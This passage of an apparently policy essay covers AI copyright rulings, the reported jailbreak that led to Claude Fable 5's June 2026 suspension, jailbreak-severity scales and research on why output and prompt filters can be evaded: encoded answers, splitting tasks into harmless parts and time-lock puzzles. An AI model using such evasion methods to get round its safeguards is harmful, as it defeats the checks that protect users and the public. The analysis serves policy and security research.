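When a chatbot's answer draws on a retrieved article, he asks whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer reproduces more than the article's facts. An answer can infringe if it reuses the article's wording and form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such reuse is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

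American judges have so far said more about training than about outputs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, leaving claims about outputs open.

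Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Taylor Wessing notes that the plaintiffs lost largely because they offered no real proof of harm to their market, and that the ruling did not consider whether the model's weights were copies. Even prompts designed to extract training text had produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, but that finding covers only those books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of the first Harry Potter novel than of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so J. K. Rowling could have presented very different evidence about that model.

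In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. He held that a jury could find a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. If the claim succeeds, developers will need more than filters that detect copied wording, since a summary can infringe without sharing a sentence with the book.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

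In June 2026, the US government forced a leading model off the market over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

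The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter's stated concern was use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export control experts told Reuters that the rules might not apply, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the company doesn't export it. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

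The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws. It adds that every model the company tried could also write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

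Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she writes that Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then had it repair the code and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the repairs. Some of the flaws were already public, and the researchers had planted the others. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and argued that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

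The government saw the matter differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials had received the jailbreak from what they called a "highly credible trusted partner", and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. It also notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The published evidence favours Moussouris on the Amazon report itself, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or reached her through the company.

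On 26 June, the government let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a rate. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

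Moussouris objected again in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She wrote that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that attackers had kept using GPT-5.5 and other models throughout. Her point about defenders is hard to dismiss, because the only drawback Anthropic conceded affects them, while the benefit is blocking something that other models would do anyway.

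The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner detects it.

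This is sensible for a single finding, but across the industry it means that each time one company releases a poorly protected model, the same jailbreak becomes less serious for all the others. CNAS proposes similar criteria, but would have two government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

### Results that no rule can command

A law can order a company to prevent infringing copies, but no program can reliably identify them. Szpunar's test depends on whether a reader still needs the original article. A developer can estimate this with matching software and human reviewers, but a judge may still disagree about a particular answer.

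Proving that a model has forgotten data is just as hard. The right to erasure suits a database, where an auditor can check that a row is gone, but the unlearning experiments showed that no comparable check exists for a model's weights.

Fable 5's classifiers block some dual-use requests for now, including those for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic explains that the difference from a crime is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, neither of which appears in the prompt. A law that forbids helping criminals doesn't give the developer this missing information. Checking customers' identities helps more than defining the crime better would.

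The order of 12 June took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model could have stopped new downloads from official sites, but not the use of existing copies. A victory for Getty would be limited in the same way, because people worldwide have already downloaded Stable Diffusion.

Attackers can also choose among models. If jailbreaking model $i$ costs $c_i$, an attacker who can use any of $n$ models pays only

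$$\min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each. FAR.AI estimated that finding one for Claude Fable 5, if one existed, would cost over $14,000. If a rule raised that cost tenfold, an attacker who could use either model would still need only about $58 to jailbreak Grok 4.5. If only the most capable model can do what the attacker wants, protecting it delays the attacker until a less protected model catches up. A rule that binds every company selling in a market can raise the lowest jailbreak cost among hosted models, but not among open-weight models already in circulation.

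### Theoretical limits on filtering

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that some of these difficulties are permanent. *LLM Censorship* (David Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments about filters that judge the meaning of an output.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it behaves in a given way. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all programs that a model might write into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes that the filter must always answer and never be wrong. A real filter can block any program it can't classify, though this increases over-refusal.

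Output filters may also miss disguised answers. If a model can follow instructions to encode its output in a way that the user can reverse but the filter cannot, the filter may be unable to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one. This requires a model that encodes long answers accurately and a filter without access to the instructions. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the prompt as well as the output, and the disguises that its testers tried often made the answers much worse. Both facts make this argument weaker when applied to today's systems, though more capable models may encode with fewer mistakes.

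The third argument from Glukhov and colleagues is that an attacker can, without disguising anything, divide a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless, ask them separately and combine the answers. This assumes the attacker knows how to divide the task and put the results together, which an expert may know but a novice often will not. They concluded that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with controls on who can get which outputs, and not only train better classifiers.

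Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to study filters that are cheaper to run than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a certain amount of computation. Let $T_{\text{filter}}$ and $T_{\text{model}}$ be the computation available to the filter and the model, and $D$ the amount needed to solve the puzzle. If

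$$T_{\text{filter}} < D < T_{\text{model}}$$

the model can recover a hidden request, while the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. They prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work, and they obtain a similar result for outputs in certain settings.

The proof assumes that these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also shows only that such models exist, and a commercial model may be unable to solve the puzzle, or may refuse the request after solving it. The result covers filters outside the model, not probes that read the model's activations, because the model may already have uncovered the request by the time the probe reads them. Ball and colleagues conclude that outside filters are not enough and that a model's judgement has to be part of the model.

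The theorems concern perfect or guaranteed filtering, so neither paper shows that filters are useless. Anthropic's filters made attacks slower and rarer. The theorems do show that no company could comply with a law requiring a filter to stop every harmful answer and no harmless one. A law could instead limit error rates in a specified test, which a company can meet.

### What law can do that a filter cannot

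A filter can prevent further copies, but it doesn't compensate rightsholders for those already made. The *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. GEMA wants licence fees for training as well as for outputs, according to IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal newsletter. Licensing also has critics. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case warns that a rash decision could leave Europe dependent on AI services from foreign multinationals without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

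Law also determines who bears the loss when a defence fails. Under Szpunar's proposal, a chatbot provider's liability can depend on whether its measures against copying are credible and effective. That would give the provider a financial reason to test its filter, keep the results and fix the faults it finds, whereas a company that has only promised to do its best can neglect this work when money is short. Minimum standards put similar pressure on the companies that do least. FAR.AI's results suggest that voluntary commitments had not been enough to make SpaceXAI and Google match their competitors' defences outside biology.

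People who test models need legal protection too, and badly written rules can hurt them. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries, added "intrusion software" to its list. According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris was on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

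Testers of AI models have less legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy was not written with jailbreaks in mind, and it does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic opened its reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension of Fable 5, when it had a strong incentive to show that it handled such reports well. They want the channel extended to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, and they want other developers to open similar channels. A statute could require such a channel from every large developer and protect the people who use it.
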